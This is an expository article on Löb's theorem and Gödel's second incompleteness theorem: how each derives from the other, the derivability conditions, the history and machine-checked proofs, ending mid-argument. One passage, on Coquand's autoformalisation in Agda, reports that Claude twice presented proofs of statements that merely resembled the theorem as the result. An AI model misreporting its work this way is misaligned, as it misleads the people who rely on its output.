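# Löb's theorem and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem: how each is derived from the other, and what this means for self-trust

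## The two theorems and the conditions they rest on

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem and Löb's theorem describe what a formal theory of arithmetic can prove about its own proofs. Kurt Gödel's theorem, published in 1931, states that a consistent theory containing enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Martin Löb's theorem, from 1955, states that such a theory proves a sentence of the form "if A is provable, then A" only when it already proves A. Each theorem follows from the other in a few lines. Both matter for self-trust because an agent that reasons from fixed axioms, and wants to rely on whatever those axioms prove, seems to need sentences that the theorems show it cannot generally prove. Researchers in AI alignment encountered this difficulty when they asked how a machine that acts only on proofs could approve a successor with the same axioms.

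A theory is a set of axioms together with the ordinary rules of logic, and it proves whatever follows from the axioms in finitely many steps. The standard example is Peano arithmetic (PA), whose axioms govern zero, adding one, addition and multiplication, and include the principle of induction. Below, T is any theory that contains PA and whose axioms a computer could list. T is consistent if it does not prove a contradiction, written ⊥, which can be any plainly refutable sentence, such as 0 = 1. We assume that T is consistent, except where its consistency is in question, because an inconsistent theory proves every sentence.

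### Coding proofs as numbers

The language of PA has symbols only for numbers, but Gödel used a code to express claims about proofs in it. The code assigns a number to each symbol, combines those into a number for each formula, and combines the formula numbers into a number for each proof, which is a finite sequence of formulas. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, the details of the scheme hardly matter so long as one can pass mechanically from expression to number and back. Operations on text then become operations on numbers. For example, an arithmetical function takes the code of A to the code of ¬A.

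Checking whether a given sequence of formulas is a proof of a given sentence is mechanical too, and every mechanical check has a matching formula in arithmetic. So there is a formula Prf(x, y) that is true exactly when x codes a proof in T of the sentence with code y. For any particular numbers n and m, T proves Prf(n, m) if n codes a proof of the sentence with code m, and ¬Prf(n, m) if it does not.

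The sentence □A (in full, □_T A) expresses that A is provable in T. It abbreviates "there is an x such that Prf(x, code of A)". The notation is a little misleading, according to the textbook chapter *The Unprovability of Consistency*, because □A contains the numeral for A's code, not A itself. Con(T), the sentence expressing that T is consistent, is ¬□⊥. Gödel's 1931 consistency sentence instead expressed that some formula is unprovable, but the two are equivalent for ordinary provability in PA.

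Much confusion about these theorems comes from treating "T proves A" and "T proves □A" as the same claim. "T proves A" is a claim about T, made in English. □A is a sentence in T's own language that is true exactly when T proves A. "T proves □A" means that T has a proof of that sentence, which doesn't guarantee that the sentence is true. □A has the form "there is a number such that...", and a theory with a false axiom might prove that such a number exists when none does. If T is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true of the natural numbers, then □A is true whenever T proves it, so T also proves A.

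The derivations also use T+B, the theory with all the axioms of T plus the sentence B. T+B proves C exactly when T proves B→C, because using B as an axiom in a proof of C amounts to assuming B. T+B is therefore inconsistent exactly when T proves ¬B. We can also express the provability of C in T+B without a new formula, as □(B→C), or □_B C for short. PA proves a formal counterpart of the first equivalence. *A note on derivability conditions* (Kurahashi, 2019) states it for theories with finitely many axioms: PA proves that a sentence follows from the axioms exactly when pure logic proves the conditional from their conjunction to the sentence.

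### The derivability conditions and the diagonal lemma

The proofs of both theorems use only three facts about □, which logicians call the derivability conditions, and no other details of Prf.

- **D1.** If T proves A, then T proves □A. In words: whatever T proves, T also proves to be provable.
- **D2.** T proves □(A→B)→(□A→□B). In words: T proves that provability carries over from a conditional and its antecedent to its consequent.
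- **D3.** T proves □A→□□A. In words: T proves that if A is provable, then it is provable that A is provable.

For ordinary provability in PA, D1 holds because a proof of A has some code number n, and checking that n codes a proof of A is a finite calculation that PA can carry out. D2 holds because one can join a proof of A→B to a proof of A and add B as the last line, and PA can prove that this always works. D3 holds because PA can formalise the whole argument for D1. This formalisation is laborious, and *The Unprovability of Consistency* omits it, describing it as "about a dozen pages of tedious tinkering". In June 2025, Bailitis, Kirst and Forster knew of only one machine-checked proof of Gödel's second theorem, Paulson's of 2015, although the first theorem had several (*Löb’s Theorem and Provability Predicates in Rocq*, 2025).

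D1 and D3 look alike and differ in an important way. D1 is a rule: given a proof of A in T, one gets a proof of □A. It does not license the implication A→□A, which is false whenever A is true but T does not prove it. D3 gives an implication, but only for sentences that already begin with a box. (Readers who look the conditions up should know that the numbering varies; the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on Gödel's theorems has D2 and D3 the other way round.)

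The remaining ingredient is the diagonal lemma, which Bailitis and colleagues credit to Rudolf Carnap in 1934. For every formula F(x) with one free variable there is a sentence G such that T proves G↔F(code of G). The construction is mechanical. Its best-known use takes F(x) to be "x is not the code of a provable sentence". The result is the Gödel sentence, for which

T proves G↔¬□G.

G is often read as "I am not provable". The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry cautions against relying on this reading, because the lemma gives only a provable equivalence, which guarantees that the two sides have the same truth value but not that they have the same meaning. The proofs need only this equivalence.

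Suppose T proves G. By D1, T proves □G. By the equivalence, T also proves ¬□G, and so T is inconsistent. A consistent T therefore does not prove G, which is half of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. His idea for the second theorem was that T can run this short argument about itself, and the three conditions are what it takes:

1. T proves G→(□G→⊥). This is one half of the equivalence.
2. By D1 and two uses of D2, T proves □G→(□□G→□⊥).
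3. By D3, T proves □G→□□G.
4. Putting lines 2 and 3 together, T proves □G→□⊥, which is the same as Con(T)→¬□G.
5. By the equivalence again, T proves Con(T)→G.

If T proved Con(T), it would prove G, and only an inconsistent T does that.

### What the two theorems state

**Gödel's second incompleteness theorem (G2).** If T proves Con(T), then T is inconsistent.

**Löb's theorem.** For every sentence A, if T proves □A→A, then T proves A.

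G2 does not rule out a proof of Con(T) in another theory. The theory T+Con(T) proves it in one line, though T+Con(T), if consistent, cannot prove its own consistency. Even a proof of Con(T) inside T would give little reassurance, since an inconsistent theory proves every statement, including its own consistency. G2 did undermine David Hilbert's plan to establish the consistency of strong theories, such as set theory, by means of much weaker ones. If set theory cannot prove its own consistency, no fragment of it can prove set theory consistent either.

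G2 also gives us a theory that proves □A for some A it does not prove. The theory is PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent. If PA is consistent, so is this theory, because otherwise PA would refute the added axiom and so prove Con(PA), contradicting G2. The new theory proves that PA has a proof of ⊥, and since every PA proof is also a proof in the new theory, it proves its own inconsistency. But it does not prove ⊥. It even proves, for each particular number, that the number is not the code of a proof of ⊥.

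Löb's theorem is less immediately surprising. The sentence □A→A means that if A is provable in T, then A holds, which seems to express only minimal confidence in one's own proofs. When T is sound, every sentence of this form is true. Together these sentences, one for each A, are called the soundness schema, or local reflection. A schema is needed because the language of arithmetic has no formula for "is true" that would let a single sentence cover every A. A wiki entry on the forum LessWrong, *Löb's theorem*, describes the natural wish for PA to contain the confidence that its users already have in it.

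T proves only the instances of the schema that are of no use, those where it already proves A. If T proves A, it also proves □A→A, since a conditional with a provable consequent is provable. By Löb's theorem, there are no other cases. For example, let A be Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. A proof in PA that "if PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true" would be as hard to find as a proof of the conjecture itself, because PA could turn the first into the second. This holds even though the conditional seems like something PA should be able to prove whether or not the conjecture is true. Or let A be a true sentence that PA does not prove, such as a certain strengthening of the finite Ramsey theorem in combinatorics. The conditional is then trivially true because its consequent is true, but PA still does not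 prove it.

This is compatible with the earlier point that a sound theory which proves □A also proves A. That point is about which sentences are theorems, whereas □A→A is a single sentence that T would have to prove without already having a proof of □A.

Gödel had seen part of this by 1933. In a short note that treated provability as an operator of modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility, he observed that no system containing arithmetic can prove every instance of the schema, since the instance for A = ⊥ expresses the system's own consistency. Halbach and Visser quote the remark in *The Henkin Sentence*. Gödel's observation shows only that at least one instance is unprovable. Löb's result is far stronger, because it shows that T proves an instance only when T already proves A.

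### Henkin's question and Löb's answer

Gödel only sketched a proof of G2 in 1931 and promised the details in a later paper, which never appeared. David Hilbert and Paul Bernays gave the first full proof in 1939, in the second volume of *Grundlagen der Mathematik*. To organize the long proof, they isolated some conditions on the proof predicate as lemmas for that purpose, including one about substituting numerals and another about equations between computable functions. Beklemishev and Shamkanov (2018), in *Some abstract versions of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem based on non-classical logics*, credit Löb with the "elegant form" of the conditions used today, which is stated wholly in terms of provability. According to Kurahashi, D1 and D2 go back to Hilbert and Bernays, and Löb added D3.

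Löb was answering a question that Leon Henkin had posed in the problem section of the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 1952, not trying to improve on G2. Gödel's sentence is equivalent to its own unprovability. Henkin asked about a sentence that expresses its own provability, that is, a sentence H for which T proves H↔□H. He wanted to know whether H is provable or independent (neither provable nor refutable). The short argument that settles G does not settle H, because neither case causes a problem: if T proves H, then H is true, and if T does not, H is false. Halbach and Visser suggest that Henkin did not list "refutable" as an option because if T refuted H, it would also prove that H is unprovable, and hence prove its own consistency, contradicting G2.

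Georg Kreisel replied in 1953 that the answer depends on the formula used to express provability. He required only that T prove the formula of exactly the code numbers of provable sentences. This allowed him to construct one formula for which the sentence is provable and another for which it is refutable. In a review the next year, Henkin objected that one of Kreisel's formulas really expresses "x is provable or x equals q", which holds of the same numbers as "x is provable" but is a different proposition. The question was still open for the standard formula.

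Löb (1955) showed in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin* that H is provable. One half of H's defining equivalence is □H→H. T proves this implication, so by Löb's theorem it also proves H. An earlier draft of the paper covered only Henkin's sentence, and a footnote thanks the referee for the general version about every sentence A. Henkin later confirmed to Visser that he had been that referee.

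### What it means to derive one theorem from the other

To claim that the two theorems are derivable from each other is to claim that a short argument can take either one as a premise and reach the other using the derivability conditions and ordinary logic, without applying the diagonal lemma again. The diagonal lemma is excluded because, together with the three derivability conditions, it is enough to prove either theorem from scratch, so an argument that could use them all would not need its premise. Material implication is too weak to express the claim, since both theorems are true and any truth materially implies every other, including that seven is prime.

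Substituting ⊥ for A in Löb's theorem gives G2. The converse takes an extra step, because G2 concerns the single sentence Con(T) while Löb's theorem covers every A. To derive Löb's theorem for a given A, we apply G2 to T with ¬A added as an axiom.

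## Proving Löb's theorem and reading off Gödel's second theorem

The proof of Con(T)→G used a sentence G equivalent to its own unprovability, ¬□G. This means G is equivalent to □G→⊥. If we replace ⊥ with another sentence B, nearly every step of the proof still works, and the result is a lemma from which we can derive Löb's theorem and G2 separately.

### Curry's paradox and the choice of G

The idea of a sentence like □G→B comes from a paradox named after the logician Haskell Curry. Let C be the sentence "if C is true, then Santa Claus exists". Suppose that C is true. Then if C is true, Santa Claus exists. Since we are supposing that C is true, Santa Claus exists. This shows that if C is true, then Santa Claus exists. But that is just C, so C is true, and Santa Claus exists. The same argument works for any other conclusion.

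C has no counterpart in arithmetic, because the language of arithmetic has no formula for "is true". It does have one for "is provable in T". Let F(x) be "if x is the code of a provable sentence, then B". The diagonal lemma gives a sentence G for which

T proves G↔(□G→B).

Curry's argument moves freely between C and "C is true". When provability replaces truth, only part of this freedom remains. If T proves G, then by D1 it also proves □G. But T has no general way to get from □G back to G, so from the assumption □G it can conclude that B is provable, though not, in general, B itself.

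### The lemma □G→□B

Suppose T proves G. By D1, T proves □G. By the equivalence, T also proves □G→B, and so it proves B. So if T proves G, then T proves B. The lemma is this same claim expressed in T's own language and proved by T:

1. T proves G→(□G→B). This is one half of the equivalence.
2. By D1, T proves □(G→(□G→B)).
3. By D2, T proves □G→□(□G→B).
4. By D2 again, T proves □(□G→B)→(□□G→□B).
5. By D3, T proves □G→□□G.
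6. Putting lines 3, 4 and 5 together, T proves □G→□B.

In line 6, □G gives both □(□G→B) and □□G, and from these □B follows by line 4. When B = ⊥, these are the same steps as in the earlier proof of G2. Dowek (2023), in *Teaching Gödel's incompleteness theorems*, extends that proof to Löb's theorem in the same way.

The lemma holds for any sentence B, whether or not B is true, provable or refutable. Each B requires a different G, but the diagonal lemma guarantees that one exists.

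The converse also holds, and a forum post, *Löb's Lemma*, proves both directions. B→(□G→B) is a tautology, so T proves B→G, and D1 and D2 turn this into □B→□G. T therefore proves □G↔□B. Löb's theorem doesn't need the converse, but it tells us what G amounts to. If we replace □G by □B in the equivalence that defines G, we find that

T proves G↔(□B→B).

So the self-referential sentence G is equivalent to the instance of the soundness schema for B. The hypothesis of Löb's theorem is that T proves this instance, which is equivalent to T proving G.

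### Two ways on from the lemma

Heck (2012) set out both continuations in *The Derivability Conditions, Again*, a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics. Heck had earlier posted a direct proof of G2 from the derivability conditions. The logician Albert Visser replied that one could write ¬□G as □G→⊥ and then replace ⊥ with an arbitrary sentence. Most of the proof stays the same after this change, and the ending determines whether it proves Löb's theorem or G2.

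To get Löb's theorem, suppose that T proves □B→B. The proof continues from line 6:

7. By line 6 and the assumption, T proves □G→B.
8. By the other half of the equivalence, T proves G.
9. By D1, T proves □G.
10. By lines 7 and 9, T proves B.

This completes the direct proof, which uses D1 twice, D2 twice and D3 once. The assumption □B→B is used only at line 7, to get from "B is provable" to B.

To get G2, we drop the assumption and set B = ⊥. Line 6 becomes □G→□⊥, and Con(T)→G follows as before. By the first incompleteness theorem, a consistent T does not prove G, so it does not prove Con(T).

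This second continuation yields slightly more than G2, because T proves Con(T)→G whether or not T is consistent. T also proves the reverse implication, by the converse of the lemma, so it proves Con(T)↔G. FormalizedFormalLogic's web page *Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* includes a machine-checked version. Any two sentences that are provably equivalent in T to their own unprovability are therefore provably equivalent to each other, since both are equivalent to Con(T). We used self-reference to find an unprovable sentence, but we could have described the same sentence, up to provable equivalence, as the consistency of T.

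Heck concluded that the proof of Löb's theorem is a natural generalisation of the most direct proof of G2, and planned to teach the two in that order from then on. Popescu and Traytel (2026), in *An Abstract Formalization of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, found the same when they wrote both proofs for a computer to check. They obtained Löb's theorem by replacing negation with "implies φ" throughout the proof of G2, where φ is an arbitrary sentence. They could then have deleted the proof of G2 as a special case, but kept it because they found it more instructive.

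Both continuations rely on the diagonal lemma, so neither is a derivation of one theorem from the other. To derive Gödel's second theorem from Löb's, we have to take Löb's theorem as given, without using its proof.

### Gödel's second theorem from Löb's theorem

Suppose T proves Con(T), which is the sentence ¬□⊥. This sentence is logically equivalent to □⊥→⊥ (some textbooks define ¬P as P→⊥), so T also proves □⊥→⊥. By Löb's theorem with A = ⊥, T then proves ⊥, so T is inconsistent. This is G2, and Sevilla Molina derives it this way in *Gödel II and Löb's theorem*.

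The derivation adds no axioms to T, and □ means provability in T throughout. But the converse derivation, of Löb's theorem from Gödel's second theorem, has to use the theory T+¬A.

The derivability conditions are needed to prove Löb's theorem, but deriving G2 from it takes only propositional logic. So if Löb's theorem holds for some formula used in place of □, G2 also holds for that formula, whatever its other properties. It follows that if a consistent theory proves its own consistency, as expressed by some unusual provability formula, then Löb's theorem fails for that formula.

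### Three instances

**Henkin sentences.** A Henkin sentence of T is a sentence H for which T proves H↔□H. Löb found that T proves every such sentence, since H↔□H implies □H→H, and T then proves H by Löb's theorem. Conversely, if T proves A, then by D1 it proves □A, and so it proves A↔□A. The Henkin sentences of T are therefore exactly its theorems, including simple ones such as 0 = 0.

For the formula that Kreisel built to make the Henkin sentence refutable, T proves the implication from "H is provable" to H but does not prove H, so the proof of Löb's theorem must fail for that formula. The diagonal lemma applies to every formula, and Kreisel ensured D1 by requiring T to prove that the formula holds of every provable sentence, so his formula must violate D2 or D3.

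**Consistency.** With A = ⊥ we get G2 again: a consistent T does not prove □⊥→⊥. The argument extends to any claim of unprovability. If T proved ¬□A for some sentence A, it would prove □A→A, because a false antecedent makes a conditional true. T would then prove A by Löb's theorem and □A by D1, so it would be inconsistent. A consistent T therefore cannot prove any sentence to be unprovable in T, even one it refutes in one step, such as 0 = 1.

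The theory T+Con(T) proves □_T ⊥→⊥ without proving ⊥. This doesn't contradict Löb's theorem, which applies only when the box expresses provability in the same theory that proves the implication. Here the box expresses provability in T, which is weaker than T+Con(T).

**Undecided sentences.** Suppose T proves neither A nor ¬A. By Löb's theorem, it proves neither □A→A nor □¬A→¬A. We can check this by hand when A is the Gödel sentence G, which is equivalent in T to ¬□G. In T, □G→G is equivalent to □G→¬□G, which is equivalent to ¬□G, and so to G. T can't prove G, so it can't prove □G→G either. Since G is also equivalent to Con(T), ¬G is equivalent to □⊥, and □¬G→¬G becomes □□⊥→□⊥. This means that if T proves its own inconsistency, then T is inconsistent. A sound T can't prove this implication, because by Löb's theorem it would then have to prove □⊥, which is false.

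### Why no paradox results

Curry's argument would establish any conclusion, but its counterpart for provability establishes B only when T already proves □B→B. If T proved every instance of this soundness schema, lines 1 to 10 would give a proof of every sentence, so a consistent T does not prove some instances.

Arbital's *Proof of Löb's theorem*, an article from a mathematics wiki, uses the same Santa Claus example. It traces the problem to the assumption that if "I am Santa Claus" is provable, then it is true. The article explains that this could fail because □A asserts only that some number codes a proof of A, and the axioms of PA are also true in structures that contain more than the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. These structures have additional "nonstandard" numbers, each larger than every ordinary number. The number that makes □A true there may be nonstandard, coding a "proof"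 with infinitely many steps. This is not a real proof, so A can be false in that structure. T proves only what holds in every structure that satisfies its axioms, so it does not prove □A→A.

Calling the supposition a "culprit" may mislead. When T is sound, the supposition is true for the ordinary numbers, which are the ones we care about, but it is unprovable in T.

### What computers have checked

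The proof of Löb's theorem takes ten lines if we assume the derivability conditions, but most of the work is in proving those conditions, as the computer-checked versions show. Lawrence Paulson completed the first machine-assisted proof of G2 in the proof assistant Isabelle and published it in an online archive as *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* (2013). Instead of PA, he used a theory of hereditarily finite sets, which are finite sets whose members, members' members and so on are also finite. This simplifies the coding, because one can build formulas as sets without first developing multiplication and prime numbers inside the theory.

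Janis Bailitis added Löb's theorem to Paulson's work in 2024 as part of a bachelor's thesis. In Bailitis's Isabelle file, D2 and D3 are separate named lemmas, D1 comes directly from Paulson, and the main proof follows lines 1 to 10. The addition takes about 100 lines, 60 for the theorem and 40 for the lemmas it needs.

The same thesis project, with Kirst and Forster as advisors, included a version for first-order arithmetic in another proof assistant, Rocq. The three presented the work at the TYPES conference in Glasgow in June 2025. They wanted to know whether they could avoid the tedious part. Kirst and an earlier collaborator had shortened the proof of the first incompleteness theorem by assuming a form of Church's thesis, an axiom on which every function from numbers to numbers has a formula that represents it in PA. Bailitis and colleagues found that this doesn't work for Löb's theorem.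 For the function that adds one, for example, the axiom supplies a formula that PA proves correct for each particular number, but it doesn't give a single proof in PA that the formula is correct for all numbers. A provability formula supplied by the axiom is therefore too weak for Löb's theorem, for which PA must prove general statements about proofs. Their Rocq proof instead assumes the three derivability conditions. They also defined a candidate provability formula in an extended version of PA and checked D1 and D2 for it, but left D3 for future work.

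By the time of the Glasgow talk, a second machine-checked proof of G2 existed besides Paulson's. Saitou and Noguchi (2026), in *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, date theirs to September 2024. They used the proof assistant Lean and stayed within arithmetic, which to their knowledge nobody had done before. Their theorem covers every consistent theory that extends IΣ₁, a fragment of PA with restricted induction, and has a suitably definable set of axioms. Writing out proofs inside IΣ₁ would have been unmanageable, so they showed that the required sentences hold in every structure satisfying its axioms and appealed to Gödel's completeness theorem, which guarantees that such sentences have proofs. They also kept the argument from the conditions to G2 separate from the construction of the provability formula, so the argument itself only involves rearranging symbols.

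A machine check guarantees that a proof establishes the statement given to the machine, but someone still has to check that the statement is the intended one. For *Auto formalisation of Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem in Binary Recursive Arithmetic* (2026), Coquand had the language model Claude write a proof of G2 for a weaker system, about 50,000 lines in the proof assistant Agda. A first attempt followed a published paper that contained a false theorem. After several days Claude reported that it had found another way to prove G2, but the statement it had proved had very little to do with Gödel's result.

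The second attempt, which followed lecture notes from 1963, failed in a similar way. The proof used a function meant to list the theorems of the system. The notes required every theorem to appear on the list, but did not explicitly require that nothing else appear. Because of that gap, a statement that looks exactly like G2 has a trivial proof, which Claude offered as the result. For example, if 0 = 1 is on the list, a consistent system cannot prove that it is absent. Coquand noticed the gap, and the final version proves G2 itself.

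## Deriving Löb's theorem from Gödel's second theorem

We can't derive Löb's theorem from G2 by substitution, because Con(T) contains no A to replace. But G2 for T is enough when T refutes A. Suppose T also proves □A→A. Then T proves ¬□A. Since a contradiction implies everything, T proves □⊥→□A, and so it proves ¬□⊥, which is Con(T). By G2, T is inconsistent and therefore proves A, as Löb's theorem requires.

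If T proves A, there is nothing to show. The remaining sentences are those that T neither proves nor refutes. G2 for T doesn't settle these, as Isaacson (2019) points out in the Oxford lecture notes *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, with the Gödel sentence as an example. To handle them, we add ¬A to T as an axiom. The larger theory refutes A, so a similar argument works there if we apply G2 to the larger theory instead of T.

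### The argument

Suppose that T proves □A→A, and let U be the theory T+¬A.

1. T proves ¬A→¬□A. This is the contrapositive of the assumption.
2. U proves ¬□A, because ¬A is an axiom of U.
3. T proves that □A is equivalent to "U proves ⊥".
4. By lines 2 and 3, U proves "U does not prove ⊥", which is Con(U).
5. By G2 for U, U is inconsistent.
6. T therefore proves A, since T+¬A is inconsistent only if T proves A.

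These lines use self-reference only through G2, which we take as already proved. The theory U depends on A, so we must apply G2 separately for each sentence A.

For example, let A be □⊥, the claim that T is inconsistent, so that U is T+Con(T). Suppose T proved □□⊥→□⊥. By contraposition, U would prove ¬□□⊥, the claim that T does not prove its own inconsistency. T proves its own inconsistency exactly when U is inconsistent, so U would prove its own consistency. By G2, U would then be inconsistent, and T would prove □⊥. A sound T does not prove □⊥, so it does not prove □□⊥→□⊥ either. We derived this result from Löb's theorem earlier, and here it follows from G2 applied to U.

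### Justifying the middle step

Line 3 needs a proof, even though it is obvious that T proves A exactly when T+¬A is inconsistent. That equivalence is a fact about T, stated in English, and line 3 requires T to prove it, using some formula that expresses provability in U. Line 5 then requires G2 to hold for U with that same formula. If we choose the formula well, we can verify both requirements using only the derivability conditions for T.

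The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* states a slightly more general form of G2, which covers any formula that satisfies the three derivability conditions over a theory, whether or not the formula comes from a way of checking proofs. If the theory is consistent, it does not prove that the formula fails to hold of ⊥. To apply this to U, we need a formula for provability in U that satisfies D1, D2 and D3 with U in place of T.

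Relativised provability, □_B C, meets this need. It abbreviates □(B→C), which is an instance of a formula with a free variable x, "T proves the conditional from B to the sentence with code x". This formula exists because we can compute the code of B→C from the code of C. We now check the conditions for T+B.

**D1.** We have to show that if T+B proves C, then T+B proves □_B C. Suppose T+B proves C. Then T proves B→C. By D1 for T, T proves □(B→C), which is □_B C. Since T+B includes T, it also proves □_B C.

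**D2.** Written out in full, the condition is

□(B→(C→D)) → (□(B→C)→□(B→D)).

Without the boxes, this is the tautology (B→(C→D))→((B→C)→(B→D)), which T proves. By D1 for T, T also proves the tautology with a box around it, and two uses of D2 for T distribute the box over its parts.

**D3.** In full, the condition is

□(B→C) → □(B→□(B→C)).

Let P be the sentence □(B→C). Since P begins with a box, D3 for T gives P→□P. The sentence P→(B→P) is a tautology, so D1 and D2 for T give □P→□(B→P). These two implications together give P→□(B→P), which is the condition.

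T proves the instances of D2 and D3, so T+B does too. The proof of G2 also needs the diagonal lemma, which holds in T for every formula and therefore in T+B. So G2 applies to T+B with □_B as its provability formula.

It remains to connect □_B with □A. Let B be ¬A. Then □_B ⊥ is the sentence □(¬A→⊥). In propositional logic, A and ¬A→⊥ are equivalent, so T proves the implication in each direction. D1 and D2 put boxes on both sides, and we find that

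T proves □A↔□_¬A ⊥.

This is line 3. U proves ¬□A by line 2, so it proves ¬□_¬A ⊥, and G2 shows that U is inconsistent.

The verification used only the fact that □ satisfies conditions D1 to D3 for T, so the derivation works for any formula that satisfies them, regardless of how that formula codes proofs.

### Using U's standard predicate

One can also express provability in U with the usual provability formula for U, written □_U. This formula is built from the one that checks proofs in T by letting it accept ¬A as one more axiom. Using □_U in the argument requires T to prove that □_U C and □_¬A C are equivalent for every C, which is the formalised deduction theorem.

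One direction is easy. We can turn a proof of ¬A→C in T into a proof of C in U by adding ¬A as an axiom and applying modus ponens.

For the other direction, take a proof of C in U and put "¬A→" in front of every line. The result is not yet a proof in T, but we can fill the gaps:

- If the original line D was an axiom of T, insert D and the tautology D→(¬A→D) before the new line.
- If it was the added axiom ¬A, the new line is ¬A→¬A, which is a tautology.
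- If it followed from earlier lines E and E→D, the new line follows from ¬A→E and ¬A→(E→D) by the tautology that we used for D2.

A rule that introduces "for all x" still works, because ¬A is a sentence and so has no free x. The last line of the new proof is ¬A→C. PA can describe this procedure and prove by induction on the number of lines that it always works. T contains PA, so T proves the equivalence.

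With ⊥ in place of C, T proves that □_U ⊥ is equivalent to □A, so the ordinary consistency sentence for U is equivalent to ¬□A. We can then apply the ordinary form of G2 to U. The machine-checked version by Saitou and Noguchi covers U, because it holds for each theory in its range with that theory's own standard provability predicate, and adding a single axiom does not take a theory out of that range. Saitou and Noguchi derived Löb's theorem directly from the derivability conditions rather than by this route.

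Smorynski's *Fifty Years of Self-Reference in Arithmetic* (1981) states in a parenthesis, as a familiar fact, that Con(T+¬A) is equivalent to ¬□A, and uses this for another purpose. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser constructed a sentence R that is equivalent in T to "for every proof of R there is a proof of ¬R with a smaller code". If T is consistent, it neither proves nor refutes R, whereas showing that T does not refute Gödel's sentence takes a stronger assumption than consistency. In T, Con(T) implies both R and Gödel's sentence. Gödel's sentence also implies Con(T), so one might expect R to imply it too.

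R is not equivalent to Con(T) over T. T+Con(T) proves ¬□¬R, the statement that T does not refute R. If T+R proved Con(T), it would therefore prove ¬□¬R too. By the equivalence, with ¬R in place of A, T+R would then prove its own consistency. By G2, T+R would be inconsistent, so T would refute R, which a consistent T does not do.

### What goes wrong if T's predicate stays in place

The derivation needs line 3, but Sevilla Molina's LessWrong article skips it when deriving Löb's theorem from G2. The article states G2 as the claim that if P is a provability predicate in a consistent theory, the theory does not prove ¬P(S) for any sentence S that it refutes. U refutes A, since ¬A is one of its axioms, and U proves ¬□A, so the article concludes that U is inconsistent.

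The conclusion is correct, but the reason given for it isn't enough. The box in ¬□A expresses provability in T, but the article applies G2 to U. G2 can be false when the theory and the predicate don't match.

For a counterexample, let T be PA and let U be PA+Con(PA). U proves ¬□_PA ⊥, which is its added axiom, and it refutes ⊥, as every theory does. If G2 held for U with PA's predicate, U would be inconsistent. But if PA is sound, then it is consistent, so Con(PA) is true. All the axioms of U are then true of the natural numbers, and nothing false follows from them, so U is consistent. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* makes the same point about set theory, where one can add a consistency statement to a sound theory, then another for the enlarged theory, and so on, without losing soundness.

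Of the three conditions, only D1 fails. For PA's predicate over U, D1 requires that whenever U proves C, U also proves □_PA C. This fails when C is Con(PA), which U proves in one line. By G2 for PA, PA does not prove Con(PA), so □_PA Con(PA) is false, and a sound U does not prove it. D2 and D3 hold because PA proves all their instances and U includes PA.

The proof of G2 breaks down for U where it applies D1 to G, the Gödel sentence of PA. Since PA proves Con(PA)→G, U proves G, and therefore also ¬□_PA G. The proof of G2 would next use D1 to get □_PA G, a contradiction. But D1 applies only to what PA proves, and G is provable in U but not in PA. So U proves both G and ¬□_PA G without contradiction, and both are true. The earlier use of D1, which put a box around one half of the equivalence for G, still works because PA itself proves that half.

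Relativised provability removes the mismatch. Let B be Con(PA). D1 now requires U to prove □_PA(Con(PA)→Con(PA)), which it does, since the sentence inside the box is a tautology. But the consistency sentence is now ¬□_B ⊥, which is equivalent to ¬□_PA ¬Con(PA), the claim that PA does not refute its own consistency. U does not have this claim as an axiom and, by G2, cannot prove it.

The short version still reaches a true conclusion because the article uses A, the sentence whose negation we added, whereas the counterexample uses the refutable sentence ⊥. If U refutes S, then T proves ¬A→¬S, and so T proves S→A. By D1 and D2, T also proves □S→□A, and hence ¬□A→¬□S. So ¬□A implies ¬□S for every sentence S that U refutes. This makes ¬□A strong enough to amount to the consistency of U, while ¬□⊥ amounts only to the consistency of T. In the example, A is □⊥, and U proves ¬□⊥ but not ¬□□⊥. Line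 3 records this special feature of A, and with that line included, the article's argument is sound.

The article also appeals to the consistency of T in its last step. This is unnecessary, because if T+¬A is inconsistent, then T proves A whether or not T is consistent.

### Where the argument uses classical logic

The last step infers A from the inconsistency of T+¬A. This inconsistency directly gives a proof in T of ¬A→⊥, which is equivalent to ¬¬A. Getting from ¬¬A to A requires classical logic, in which every sentence is either true or false (the law of excluded middle). Intuitionistic logic lacks this law, so ¬¬A is generally weaker than A. The last step therefore yields only ¬¬A in an intuitionistic theory such as Heyting arithmetic, the counterpart of PA with the same axioms for numbers.

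The argument runs into difficulty before that, at line 3. The sentence □_¬A ⊥ is □(¬A→⊥), which is □¬¬A. Line 3 requires □¬¬A to imply □A, but without excluded middle we have only the converse. So U proves ¬□A, but the sentence expressing its consistency is ¬□¬¬A, which is stronger, and G2 does not yet apply.

The argument does work if T proves □¬¬A→¬¬A. Then ¬A implies ¬□¬¬A, so U proves its own consistency, and T therefore proves ¬¬A. But this is Löb's theorem for ¬¬A, not for A. To get A by this route, we need T to prove ¬¬A→A.

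The direct proof yields A in Heyting arithmetic too, because none of its ten lines uses excluded middle or removes a double negation. Halbach and Visser mention that Michael Beeson used a formal version of Löb's theorem to show that two theorems about computable operations are independent of Heyting arithmetic.

Deriving G2 from Löb's theorem also works without excluded middle, since it only needs ¬□⊥ to mean the same as □⊥→⊥. So only the derivation of Löb's theorem from G2 relies on the classical step.

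G2 itself does not depend on excluded middle either, but Beklemishev and Shamkanov found that Gödel's argument presupposes contraction for sentences that begin with a box. Contraction lets one use the same assumption twice. We relied on it in line 6 of the proof of □G→□B, where we used □G twice. Classical and intuitionistic logic both allow contraction, but some weaker logics do not.

### Proving the theorem for U by way of the halting problem

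Instead of quoting G2 for U, we can prove it by reasoning about computer programs, in an argument similar to Alan Turing's proof that no program can decide which programs halt. The argument uses the fact that if a program halts, PA proves that it halts, because the steps of the run can be written out as a proof in PA. If a program runs forever, PA may not prove that it does.

Let Z be a program that takes another program as input and searches through all the proofs in U for a proof that the input program never halts when run on its own code. Z halts if it finds one and otherwise searches forever. Let N be the sentence "Z never halts when run on its own code."

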